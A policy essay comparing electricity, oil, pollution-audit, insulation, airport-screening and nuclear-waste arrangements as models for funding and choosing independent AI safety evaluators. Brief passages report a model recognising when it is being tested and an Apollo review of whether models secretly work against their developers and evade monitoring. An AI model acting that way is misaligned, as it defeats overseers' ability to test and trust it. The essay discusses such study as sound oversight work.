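Under the new rules, RTE uses a published method to calculate how much capacity is needed and passes the result to CRE, which makes a proposal to the energy minister. The minister then sets a demand curve, a schedule of how much capacity RTE should buy at each price. RTE contracts with the plants, and suppliers pay a tax based on what their customers use at peak times (CRE, *Answer to the Cross-Border Participation in the CRM Consultation from SEM (25-071)*, 2026). RTE will buy most of the capacity in two auctions, held four years and one year ahead.

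There was time for only one auction before the first winter, and it was held on 6 July 2026. RTE bought 82.4 gigawatts at €28,183 a megawatt, according to *First Successful Auction for the New French Capacity Mechanism!* by Artelys, the firm that designed the algorithm for choosing the winners. If every megawatt earned that price, the bill for the winter would be about €2.3 billion. The Commission had estimated €2 billion a year, and CRE put the cost of the old scheme in 2021 at about €2 billion. Under central buying, France has bought capacity before the winter, but there is no sign yet of a lower bill.

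The first auction was also an easy test, because CRE (2026) saw little risk to supply in the winter of 2026–27. It expects more difficulty in 2030–31. Only a winter with tight supply will show whether RTE's forecast is better than the suppliers' combined estimates.

A central buyer can also have reasons to buy too much. The public will blame the grid operator for a blackout, while its customers pay for the spare plants. In France, the grid operator, RTE, is a subsidiary of EDF, whose group held about 68 percent of certified capacity in 2025, so a generous estimate of the need raises the income of RTE's parent company. The competition authority therefore wants the energy regulator, CRE, to watch closely how RTE estimates how much capacity is needed, and publishing the method should make that easier.

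One clear advantage of the central buyer is that it can avoid paying twice for the same supply. Electricity from neighbouring countries will usually flow into France during a shortage whether or not a French contract covers it, so RTE, the French grid operator, subtracts these expected imports from the amount it needs to buy. It does this once, in a single forecast, whereas dozens of suppliers would each have to guess their share of the imports.

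### California centralises only local capacity

California has moved part of its scheme to central buyers and left the rest with suppliers. It began with local capacity, where a city may depend on a few nearby plants. In 2018 the CPUC compared the two approaches and favoured a central buyer. In June 2020 it appointed two large utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison (SCE), to buy all the local capacity required in their areas for 2023 on behalf of every supplier there. CAISO's *Tariff Amendment to Recognize Central Procurement Entities in Resource Adequacy Processes* (2022) then adapted the grid operator's rules to the change.

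Commissioner Liane Randolph said that having many companies buy "small strips" of local capacity was expensive and raised concerns about market power, Utility Dive reported. If an area can't do without a particular plant, each small supplier has to buy part of that plant's capacity, while one large buyer can bargain for all of it. The large buyer can also check whether the purchases add up to what the area needs, which matters because the regulator wanted to reduce expensive last-minute backup purchases.

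Many of the customers were served by community choice aggregators, local public bodies like MCE that buy power for their residents. The aggregators objected that the change would take away their control over costs and replace a market of many buyers with one dominated by PG&E and SCE, according to the American Public Power Association. They also feared for their investments. A community that pays for batteries in its residents' homes reduces the need for local plants, but under central buying it would have to share the saving with every supplier's customers. Silicon Valley Clean Energy said the plan would put about 5 megawatts of solar panels and batteries at risk, according to Greentech Media's *California's Central Procurement Conundrum and Why Community Choice Aggregators Are Crying Foul*.

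The CPUC let suppliers count their own local plants and batteries towards the total, which reduces how much the central buyers must purchase. It also asked for proposals on how to compensate those suppliers. San Diego stayed out of the new system. More than 80 percent of the capacity its suppliers need has to be local, so central buying would have left them very little to buy themselves.

Some AI testing resembles local capacity. Many firms can check whether a company has filed its reports, but very few people can safely test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. If several developers have to hire the same few specialists, they will bid up the price without getting more tests done, at least until new people are trained. A central buyer may be useful for this specialist testing, even if developers arrange the rest themselves.

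### Three ways to hold emergency oil

Governments have agreed on how much oil to hold in reserve but left open who should hold it. Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrialised countries founded after the oil crisis of 1973, must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, based on the daily average for the previous calendar year. The IEA deducts 10 percent of a country's stocks for oil that is hard to get out, such as the layer at the bottom of a tank. A country with net imports of a million barrels a day therefore needs about 100 million barrels in storage to be credited with 90 million, ignoring some smaller adjustments. Countries that export more oil than they import have no such duty.

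IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes three ways to meet the requirement:

- Companies hold the oil. The government requires importers, refiners or wholesalers to keep a minimum stock based on their share of imports or sales. Nine countries, including Britain, Australia and Switzerland, use this method alone.
- A stockholding agency, set up by law or by the industry, holds the oil for the government or for companies. Germany, Ireland and five other countries rely on agencies.
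- The state owns the oil, usually pays for it from the central budget and keeps it only for emergencies. The United States, New Zealand and the Czech Republic do this.

Another twelve countries combine company stocks with stocks held by either an agency, as in France and Spain, or the state, as in Japan and South Korea.

A company's duty to hold oil can cost less than it first appears, but may also add less protection, because the oil it already holds for everyday business counts towards the national total. A refinery that needs 40 days of oil in its tanks to operate can't release all of it in a crisis without shutting down. The French scheme had a similar weakness because it paid for plants that would have stayed open anyway. An AI law could repeat the problem by letting developers count testers they already employ for other work.

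IEA members hold more than 1.2 billion barrels in public stocks and roughly 600 million in company stocks held under government orders (Gaudiaut, 2026, *How long would countries' oil stocks last?*). In March 2026, when war in the Middle East disrupted shipping, they agreed to release 400 million barrels, the largest release in the agency's history. Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree release 400 mbl oil stocks* lists 172 million barrels from the United States, 19.5 million from Germany and 13.5 million from Britain, so all three methods contributed. In the March 2022 release, over two-thirds of the oil came from public stocks and nearly a third from companies, according to the IEA.

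A government or agency can sell its own barrels. To release company stocks, the government lowers the minimum that companies must hold, and they may then sell or use the difference. A company that expects prices to rise may prefer to wait. But most of the company oil in the 2022 release was refined fuel that drivers and airlines could use immediately, while the public stocks were mostly crude.

Companies can also trade their duties. Under a ticket, a refiner with surplus oil reserves some of it for another company for a fee, usually for three months. The buyer may take the oil in a crisis, and it counts towards the buyer's duty instead of the seller's. Tickets give a supplier obligation some of the savings of a shared reserve without a central buyer.

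### How many AI evaluators a shared pool would need

The same arithmetic applies to AI testing. Suppose each of five developers needs 20 evaluators for a full quarter whenever it releases a major model. Each has a one-in-four chance of a release in any quarter, independent of the others. If the law requires every developer to keep its own team, the industry will employ 100 evaluators. On average, 75 of them will have no release to test.

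With a shared pool, the number needed depends on how many releases fall in the same quarter. The chance of exactly k releases is

C(5, k) × (1/4)^k × (3/4)^(5−k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to pick k developers out of five. In 1,024 quarters, one would expect no releases in 243, one release in 405, two in 270, three in 90, four in 15 and five in just one.

A pool of 60 can handle three releases at once, so it is large enough in 1,008 of the 1,024 quarters, or 98.4 percent. It falls short about once every 16 years. A pool of 40 is large enough in 89.6 percent of quarters and falls short about once every two and a half years.

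Electricity regulators compare the cost of extra capacity with the harm from the shortages it would prevent, and the same comparison can help a government decide how many AI evaluators to fund. At $400,000 a year for each specialist, a team of 20 evaluators costs $2 million a quarter. A third team, which raises the total from 40 evaluators to 60, would be needed in 10.4 percent of quarters, so it would cost about $19 million for each shortage it prevented. That figure rises to $128 million for a fourth team and about $2 billion for a fifth. A government should pay for the fourth team only if it thinks that leaving one model without testers for a quarter would do more than $128 million of harm.

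The savings from sharing depend on releases being independent of one another. Electricity suppliers can share reserves because a factory, an office and a house usually reach their peak demand at different times. Sharing saves much less in a cold spell, when everyone turns up the heating on the same evening. AI developers' needs may also peak together if one company's launch prompts its rivals to bring theirs forward.

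Suppose that one quarter in four is busy, and that each developer has a 70 percent chance of a release in that quarter. In the other quarters the chance is 10 percent. Each developer still releases a model in one quarter out of four on average.

| Size of the pool | Quarters in which it is enough, independent releases | Quarters in which it is enough, clustered releases |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 89.6% | 78.4% |
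| 60 | 98.4% | 86.8% |
| 80 | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

The pool of 60 now falls short about once every two years. To have enough people in 98.4 percent of quarters, the government would need all 100, which would eliminate the saving. If it accepted 95.8 percent, it could still manage with 80. Tickets between developers would fail for the same reason, since nobody would have spare evaluators to lend in a busy quarter.

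The 70 percent figure is invented. To replace it with a real one, a government would need the release plans that the American AI Security Act would make developers hand over. A central buyer could also use these plans to spread out the work, for example by starting some tests before a model is finished.

### Where the comparison with electricity fails

A shortage of testers is in one way easier to manage than a shortage of power. Electricity supply has to meet demand at every moment, but a developer can wait a month to release a model. A smaller pool of testers would therefore only delay releases, unless the law let developers release untested models after a deadline.

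Forecasting how much reserve is needed is harder for AI than for electricity. Grid operators have decades of weather records and know roughly how often a plant breaks down. A government hiring evaluators for four years from now would have to guess how many companies will be building frontier models by then and how long a proper test will take. It could buy most of the capacity on short contracts, but these give people little reason to train for the work.

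A barrel of oil stored in 2020 was still useful in 2026, but AI tests go out of date quickly, as AISI's Zero Energy range did. Some people in a pool of 60 will therefore be busy building new tests, which leaves fewer than 60 for other work.

The most serious difference is that electricity capacity has an agreed unit, the megawatt. A meter can show whether a plant delivered the 100 megawatts its owner promised, and one plant's megawatt can usually replace another's. Counting evaluators doesn't measure safety capacity in the same way, because a biologist can't replace a specialist in computer intrusion, and five excellent testers may find a danger that twenty mediocre ones miss. There is also no agreed figure for the harm from one missing test, so the $128 million comparison above can only show what a government would have to believe.

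This problem would be worst under a supplier obligation with tradable certificates. If a law required each developer to secure 20 evaluators, the cheapest way to comply would be to hire 20 inexperienced ones. Counting hours or completed tests instead would encourage long or easy tests. A central buyer would also be tempted to put numbers ahead of quality if the politicians overseeing it judged it by the size of its staff, although it could at least compare different teams' work on the same model. Even then, it would need longer to discover a bad test than the minutes a grid operator needs to discover a failed power plant.

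## Who chooses the inspector, and what that does to quality

No instrument can measure whether an AI model is safe, so a government that wants to know usually has to trust the people who tested it. The company that built the model has often hired those testers.

A company that hires its own inspector can choose a lenient one without bribing anybody. It can get quotes from three firms, notice which asks the fewest questions, and drop any firm that gave it a bad report last year. Inspectors know this, so even a conscientious one may soften a damaging finding. An inspector that weighs only money will give an undeserved pass when

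K + d × V > p × L

Here K is what the inspector saves by doing less work, V is the value of the client's future business, and d is how much a bad report raises the chance of losing that business. The chance that someone discovers the false pass is p, and L is what the inspector would then lose.

Suppose an AI evaluator can save $200,000 by cutting its tests short. The developer's future business is worth $10 million to the evaluator, and a bad report would raise the chance of losing that business by 30 percentage points. A false pass is therefore worth $3.2 million to the evaluator. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent and discovery would cost the evaluator $20 million, the expected loss is $1 million, so the evaluator has a financial incentive to issue the false pass.

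If a public body assigned the evaluator, the developer couldn't drop it, and the evaluator would gain only the $200,000 saved on testing from a false pass. The public body could instead re-check one evaluation in five. If the re-checks always exposed a false pass, the evaluator's expected loss would rise to at least $4 million, which would also be enough to deter one. But if the evaluator earned less from its work and had only $10 million to lose, re-checks alone would not be enough.

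### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plants hire and pay. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

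The scheme barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

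The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers and the regulator put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
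- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

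Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they presumably attracted less attention than a much lower reading would have. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The improvement remained when the researchers compared the same firm's work in the two groups, so it came from the changed incentives rather than from the new system attracting more honest firms.

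About six months after the last audits, a separate survey also found that average pollution at plants under the new rules was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary from plant to plant). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Gujarat's regulator can close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and it reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most if auditors reported honestly. Accurate audits might have changed little if the regulator had not been willing to act on them.

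The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the re-checks. Without re-checks, a plant could pay a well-paid auditor a little extra for a false report. They have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own, but it comes from comparing the two years, not from random assignment. A government that copied only one part could not count on the same result.

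Auditors in both groups also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters during the visit and turn them off afterwards. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a model recognises that it is being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes did.

Pollution readings are easier to re-check than much AI testing. A second team can return to the same chimney with the same equipment and compare its reading with a legal limit. An automated hacking test would also be easy to repeat. But re-checking a six-week investigation of how a company trained its model might take a second team weeks, and there is no agreed limit to judge the result against.

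### Britain's badly fitted insulation

Britain's Energy Company Obligation put the legal duty on energy suppliers and left the work, and most of the checking, to other private companies. Its fourth version, ECO4, began in April 2022 and required larger suppliers to fund insulation and other improvements, mainly in low-income homes, until they reached a set total of energy bill savings. The smaller Great British Insulation Scheme followed in 2023 and worked in much the same way.

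The National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025) reports that 98 percent of homes given external wall insulation under the two schemes had major faults that needed fixing, often because water could get in and cause mould. That is between 22,000 and 23,000 homes. In 6 percent of homes, faults such as inadequate ventilation posed an immediate risk to health or safety. For internal wall insulation, 29 percent of homes had major faults. The government estimated these rates from inspections of 758 projects completed before mid-January 2025.

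The energy suppliers were legally responsible for achieving the savings, but the schemes set no specific requirements for the quality of the work they funded. A supplier only had to check that the insulation's installer was registered with TrustMark, the government-endorsed quality scheme. The government also based the expected savings on a typical measure in a typical home, so a supplier could receive credit even if the insulated wall let in rain.

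Each project also had a retrofit coordinator, who managed it and was meant to stop the installer from cutting corners. But installers often employed the coordinators or gave them contracts, so a coordinator who rejected bad work risked losing the next job. The quality standards didn't require coordinators to visit the site until 2025, when the government had the standards revised.

Certification bodies inspected samples of installers' work as often as the standard required, but they couldn't see how many projects each installer had completed, and installers could manipulate the system to face fewer checks. TrustMark, which collected the inspection results, told the auditors that it lacked the funding to hire enough inspectors or build its data systems sooner. Those systems were not all working until late 2024. The energy regulator, Ofgem, administered the schemes but had to rely on TrustMark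 for quality.

The National Audit Office blames the whole system, including a government department that gave itself few ways to intervene and assumed the system was working. But the first failure was in the duty. Suppliers needed savings on paper, so they had little reason to pay for careful work or question a cheap installer. The coordinators could have caught the problem next, but many depended on the installers for their income. ECO4 had been running for two and a half years by October 2024, when TrustMark's analysis revealed how widespread the faults were.

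Two government-funded insulation programmes, the Social Housing Decarbonisation Fund and the Home Upgrade Grant, did much better. Comparable inspections found major faults in 12 percent of their external wall insulation and 10 percent of their internal wall insulation, which is still high. TrustMark's quality scheme covered these programmes too, so TrustMark alone is unlikely to explain the gap. One plausible reason is that the money went to local authorities and housing associations. A housing association that owns a building has to deal with any damp that bad work causes, so it has a reason to check the work before paying. But nobody assigned homes to the programmes at random, so differences in the buildings or installers may also explain the gap.

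Repairs have been slow. By September 2025, installers had repaired 2,934 of the more than 30,000 homes thought to need repairs. The original installer has to pay, and a guarantee should cover up to £20,000 if the installer has gone out of business. TrustMark warned that some directors might close their companies and start new ones to avoid the cost, which is a small-scale example of the judgment-proof problem. Many of the suppliers that had funded the work were large enough to pay for proper checks, but the law didn't require them to.

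An AI law that only required developers to complete evaluations could fail in the same way. If it also held them responsible for missed dangers, developers would have some reason to want a strict evaluator, although they might still hope that nobody would discover what the evaluator had missed.

### Airport screeners before and after 2001

In the United States, airport security went from a duty on companies to a public service within a year. From the early 1970s, airlines were responsible for screening passengers and usually hired low-priced contractors to do it. The Federal Aviation Administration set the rules and could fine airlines for lapses.

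In 2000 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported that screener turnover at 19 large airports had averaged 126 percent over one year. Starting pay at many of those airports was $6 an hour or less. In government tests, screeners had missed 13 percent of dangerous objects in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987, and the agency found that detection kept declining in the 1990s. An airline had little reason to pay for better screening than its rivals had, because passengers mostly chose flights by price and schedule and couldn't see how good the screening was.

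After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created what became the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to put federal screeners in almost every commercial airport. Federal rules before the attacks allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, so the attacks alone don't prove that the contractors had failed.

The federal service paid more and trained its staff for longer. By the mid-2000s it was losing roughly a fifth of its screeners each year, a far smaller share than the contractors had lost. But in 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock explosives or weapons past its screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. That figure can't be compared with the 20 percent from 1987, because the earlier tests used objects that were easier to spot.

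Congress also kept private screeners at five airports, including San Francisco and Kansas City. The TSA now chose and paid the contractors, which had to follow federal procedures and match federal pay. In 2004 the consultancy BearingPoint found no evidence that these screeners performed worse than federal ones. The homeland security department's inspector general told Congress that the two groups had performed about equally poorly. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that private screeners scored slightly above the national average on some measures and slightly below on others.

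In 2007 USA Today described a classified report on covert tests in which federal screeners missed about 75 percent of fake bombs in Los Angeles and 60 percent in Chicago, while San Francisco's private screeners missed about 20 percent. These results favored the contractor, but the inspector general had found that between August 2003 and May 2004, staff of both the contractor and the TSA at San Francisco tracked undercover testers and warned the screeners. The later tests may have been fair, but the earlier episode shows how easily a contractor and the local officials who oversee it can work together against the testers.

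The airport record therefore gives little evidence that public employees do better work than contractors. Once the government chose the private screeners, paid for them and set their wages, they did about as well as federal staff. Turnover probably fell after 2001 more because of pay than because of who employed the screeners. Covert testing revealed weaknesses in both groups, so a public AI tester needs outside checks just as a private one does.

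### AI companies choose their own evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review reports that, under the accord, each company should set up internal controls and an internal team to check them. Each should also bring in an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee make sure problems are fixed.

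The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor, specify what the auditor should test or require the company to publish the results, and it gives the government no part in choosing the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could both honour the accord with assessments of very different quality. Her company sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter standards, but the gap is plain from the accord's text.

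Two of the signatories had already promised more. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and can see how a model developed and ask staff about it.

Anthropic started with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. CNBC (2026) reports that Faculty's staff will test safeguards and assess whether Anthropic's models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, though it says pooled or government money would be better in the long term. It acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. It was in talks with METR and other non-profit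 evaluators that planned to use their own money.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord.

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The team will check whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred when OpenAI's staff used the models, and whether it would show up in the models' written reasoning. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists relevant code, training data and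 unfinished versions of models among the material Apollo will receive.

OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide it merely because it is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

Apollo will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

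These terms protect Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence. A reader may learn that Apollo is worried but not see why, and OpenAI could dispute the finding while keeping the evidence confidential. Still, the rule puts some pressure on OpenAI, because a public note that it refused to confirm something would embarrass the company.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample versions of the model and OpenAI's monitoring records. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test how well OpenAI's monitoring catches misbehaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

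Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training and help fix problems. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. If OpenAI adopts Goodfire's fixes, Goodfire could end up assessing its own work, a conflict that Desai also warns about. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. But he adds that Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer, or at least a possible offer, of more than $5 billion from OpenAI, which suggests that it values its independence.

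Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and decides whom they may interview. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. That proposal ideally called for access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee doing similar research. Mowshowitz agrees that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, but he considers the assessors credible and the work valuable, and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to accept it.

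More time on site is an improvement. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack in the summer, its three-person team had six days at OpenAI and so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents. METR warned in its report that those agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Six people working for four months can read more of the evidence themselves.

### The dismissed researchers

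Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, and that the case involved work with an outside evaluation organisation. The three people, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts reproduced in the Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He said talking to METR was part of his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its models reason. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety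 organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. In an open letter described in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a serious breach of trust beyond anything the letter mentions. It also says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it tolerates good-faith mistakes, and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups. It has not described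 the additional breach, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can break the rules while doing useful safety work. But whatever happened, an OpenAI researcher who talks to an Apollo evaluator now has a reason to say as little as possible. Clear written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would help. Legal protection would help too, because California's whistleblower rules cover reports to public authorities and to people inside the company with the power to investigate, but not to an outside evaluator.

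Gujarat's auditors needed such protection less because they could measure a chimney's emissions without a worker's help. An AI evaluator may not know which of ten thousand training records to open until someone who worked on the model tells them.

### How the AI arrangements compare with Gujarat's rules

The table compares the AI arrangements with the four changes made in Gujarat. Its last row adds the regulator, whose willingness to punish bad results probably helped reduce pollution.

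| Feature of the Gujarat system | White House accord | Anthropic and Faculty | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company chooses the checker | No | No | No |
| The company doesn't pay the checker | Left open | No, Anthropic pays | METR says it takes no money from frontier developers |
| Someone else re-checks a sample of the work | Not required | None announced | None announced, though some of the assessors' subjects overlap |
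| Pay depends on accuracy | Not required | None announced | None announced |
| A regulator receives the findings and can act on them | No | No settled rules on reporting | Public reports, which a regulator could use |

Illinois's audit duty will not fill the first gap, because developers there will still hire their own auditors. METR refuses money from frontier developers, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depends on OpenAI for access. Public testers also depend on developers for access where testing is voluntary. For such testers, V in the formula above would stand for access instead of fees, and d would be just as large.

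Choosing evaluators at random would currently do less for AI than it did in Gujarat, because there are few AI evaluators and they know the companies well. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to a researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation after the investigation ended, and an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. People in the field reply that the field has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to the work. If every evaluator in the pool has ties to the developers, random selection would stop a developer from picking its favourite but wouldn't produce an independent evaluator.

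Re-checks may be the easiest safeguard to add. A public body such as AISI could repeat a random sample of an evaluator's automated tests and publish how often the results agreed. It could also base part of evaluators' pay on whether they spotted models with planted dangerous abilities, much as airports test screeners with fake bombs. This would work without knowing in advance whether the developer's real model was dangerous. The people running the exercise would have to keep it secret from both the evaluator and the developer, to guard against the kind of tip-offs that spoiled the tests in San Francisco.

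## What happens when the state takes over a producer's duty

An outside evaluator's job usually ends after a few weeks or months, but some safety duties last for decades. The owners of nuclear power stations have to do something with spent fuel, which stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. In 1982 Congress made the federal government responsible for disposing of it and charged the electricity companies a fee. Finland left disposal to the companies. By December 2026 the Finnish companies had a repository built and licensed, while the US government had still not settled on a site.

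### The American promise

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act made the government responsible for disposal and the companies responsible for its cost, as the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025* explains. The department promised in contracts to start disposing of the fuel by 31 January 1998. In return, the companies paid 0.1 cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold. A company that sold 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year from a large reactor owed $8 million, and the whole industry paid about $750 million a year, according to The Electricity Forum's *Nuclear industry sues DOE over waste fee*.

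The department had nowhere to put the fuel in 1998 and still doesn't. In 1987 Congress had narrowed the search to one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration suspended work there. The first Trump administration asked for money in three successive budgets to revive the project, but Congress refused. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law authorises.

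The fuel therefore stayed at the power stations, and the companies sued for the cost of storing it. According to the Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), by 30 September 2025 the government had paid $8.9 billion in settlements and $3.3 billion after court judgments, and it expected to pay between $38.6 billion and $44.3 billion more. In that financial year it paid $1.12 billion, or about $3 million a day, yet its estimate of what it still owed rose by almost as much. Even this estimate assumes that Congress will change the law and pay for a temporary storage site.

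The money for the repository remains in a government fund. The companies have paid in $21.8 billion since 1983, and investments have earned another $37.3 billion, according to the department's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. In the 2025 financial year, the fund earned $1.9 billion, and Congress let the department spend $12 million from the fund. The department requests the same amount for oversight and safety work in its *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Electricity companies and state regulators sued to stop the fee, and the department suspended it in 2014 after losing, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy (2026).

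A company that owed $1 billion a year for a missed deadline would have a strong reason to catch up. The department has much less reason, because the damages come from the Judgment Fund rather than its own budget. The Judgment Fund is a standing pool of taxpayers' money for court awards against the government, and Congress doesn't have to vote on each payment. The department can't use the nuclear waste fund either, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that it can't cover the companies' storage costs. No regulator can fine Congress for failing to provide a site. The lawsuits have compensated the companies fairly well, but they have put little pressure on the officials and legislators who could end the delay.

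In January 2026 the department tried again by inviting states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could make fuel, recycle it and dispose of the waste. It received 28 applications from 26 states and announced on 1 December that it was drafting agreements with Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah. In Oklahoma private companies would pay for the campus, and the Texas firm Deep Isolation would bury canisters in steel-lined boreholes, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026). Congress would have to legislate first, and no state has signed a final agreement.

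### Finland's producers build a repository

Finnish law keeps the companies that produce nuclear waste responsible for disposing of it. The two companies with reactors, TVO and Fortum, own 60 and 40 percent of Posiva, which began digging on the island of Olkiluoto in 2004. On 22 October 2026 the government gave Posiva an operating licence, the first any country has granted for a spent-fuel repository.

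Posiva is allowed to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of spent fuel in about 3,300 canisters, more than 400 metres down. It plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year and expects to finish in the 2120s. But World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva can't start until the nuclear safety regulator, STUK, has inspected the plant, and that it has given no start date. Finland is therefore far ahead of the United States, although neither country has put any spent fuel in a permanent repository.

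The Finnish project is also late. When the government approved construction in 2015, Rosendahl's *Finland approves underground nuclear waste storage plan* reported that the repository might open around 2023. The ministry in charge first asked for STUK's opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline more than once, and STUK finished in August 2026. A duty on producers doesn't prevent delay, but in Finland the producers bear much of its cost, so they have a reason to keep going.

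Each company also has to pay in advance into a state-run fund meant to cover the remaining cost of dealing with its waste, including demolishing its reactors. The fund held €3.0 billion at the end of 2025, according to a ministry figure that OKDiario reports. If Fortum collapsed, Finland would still have money to continue the work. Without the fund, a duty that runs into the 2120s would depend on two electricity companies surviving for another century.

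The Finnish state will eventually take responsibility too, but only after Posiva has filled and closed the repository. Posiva must keep the essential records for the state to use afterwards. The companies are responsible while they can still affect the quality of the work, and the state takes over for the thousands of years that no company could plausibly cover. The EU's carbon storage rules follow a similar order. A storage operator normally remains responsible for at least 20 years after closing a site, and must contribute to the cost of later monitoring before the state accepts responsibility for the site.

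### Consent, geology and scale

Two countries are too few to show that the choice of duty holder caused the difference. Local consent may have mattered more. Finnish law gives a host municipality a veto, and the council of Eurajoki voted for the repository in 2000. Eurajoki already had TVO's reactors and the tax revenue from them. Nevada has no nuclear power stations, and politicians from both parties there have opposed Yucca Mountain for decades, as the Pahrump Valley Times' *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’* notes. The state formally rejected the project in 2002, but Congress overrode it.

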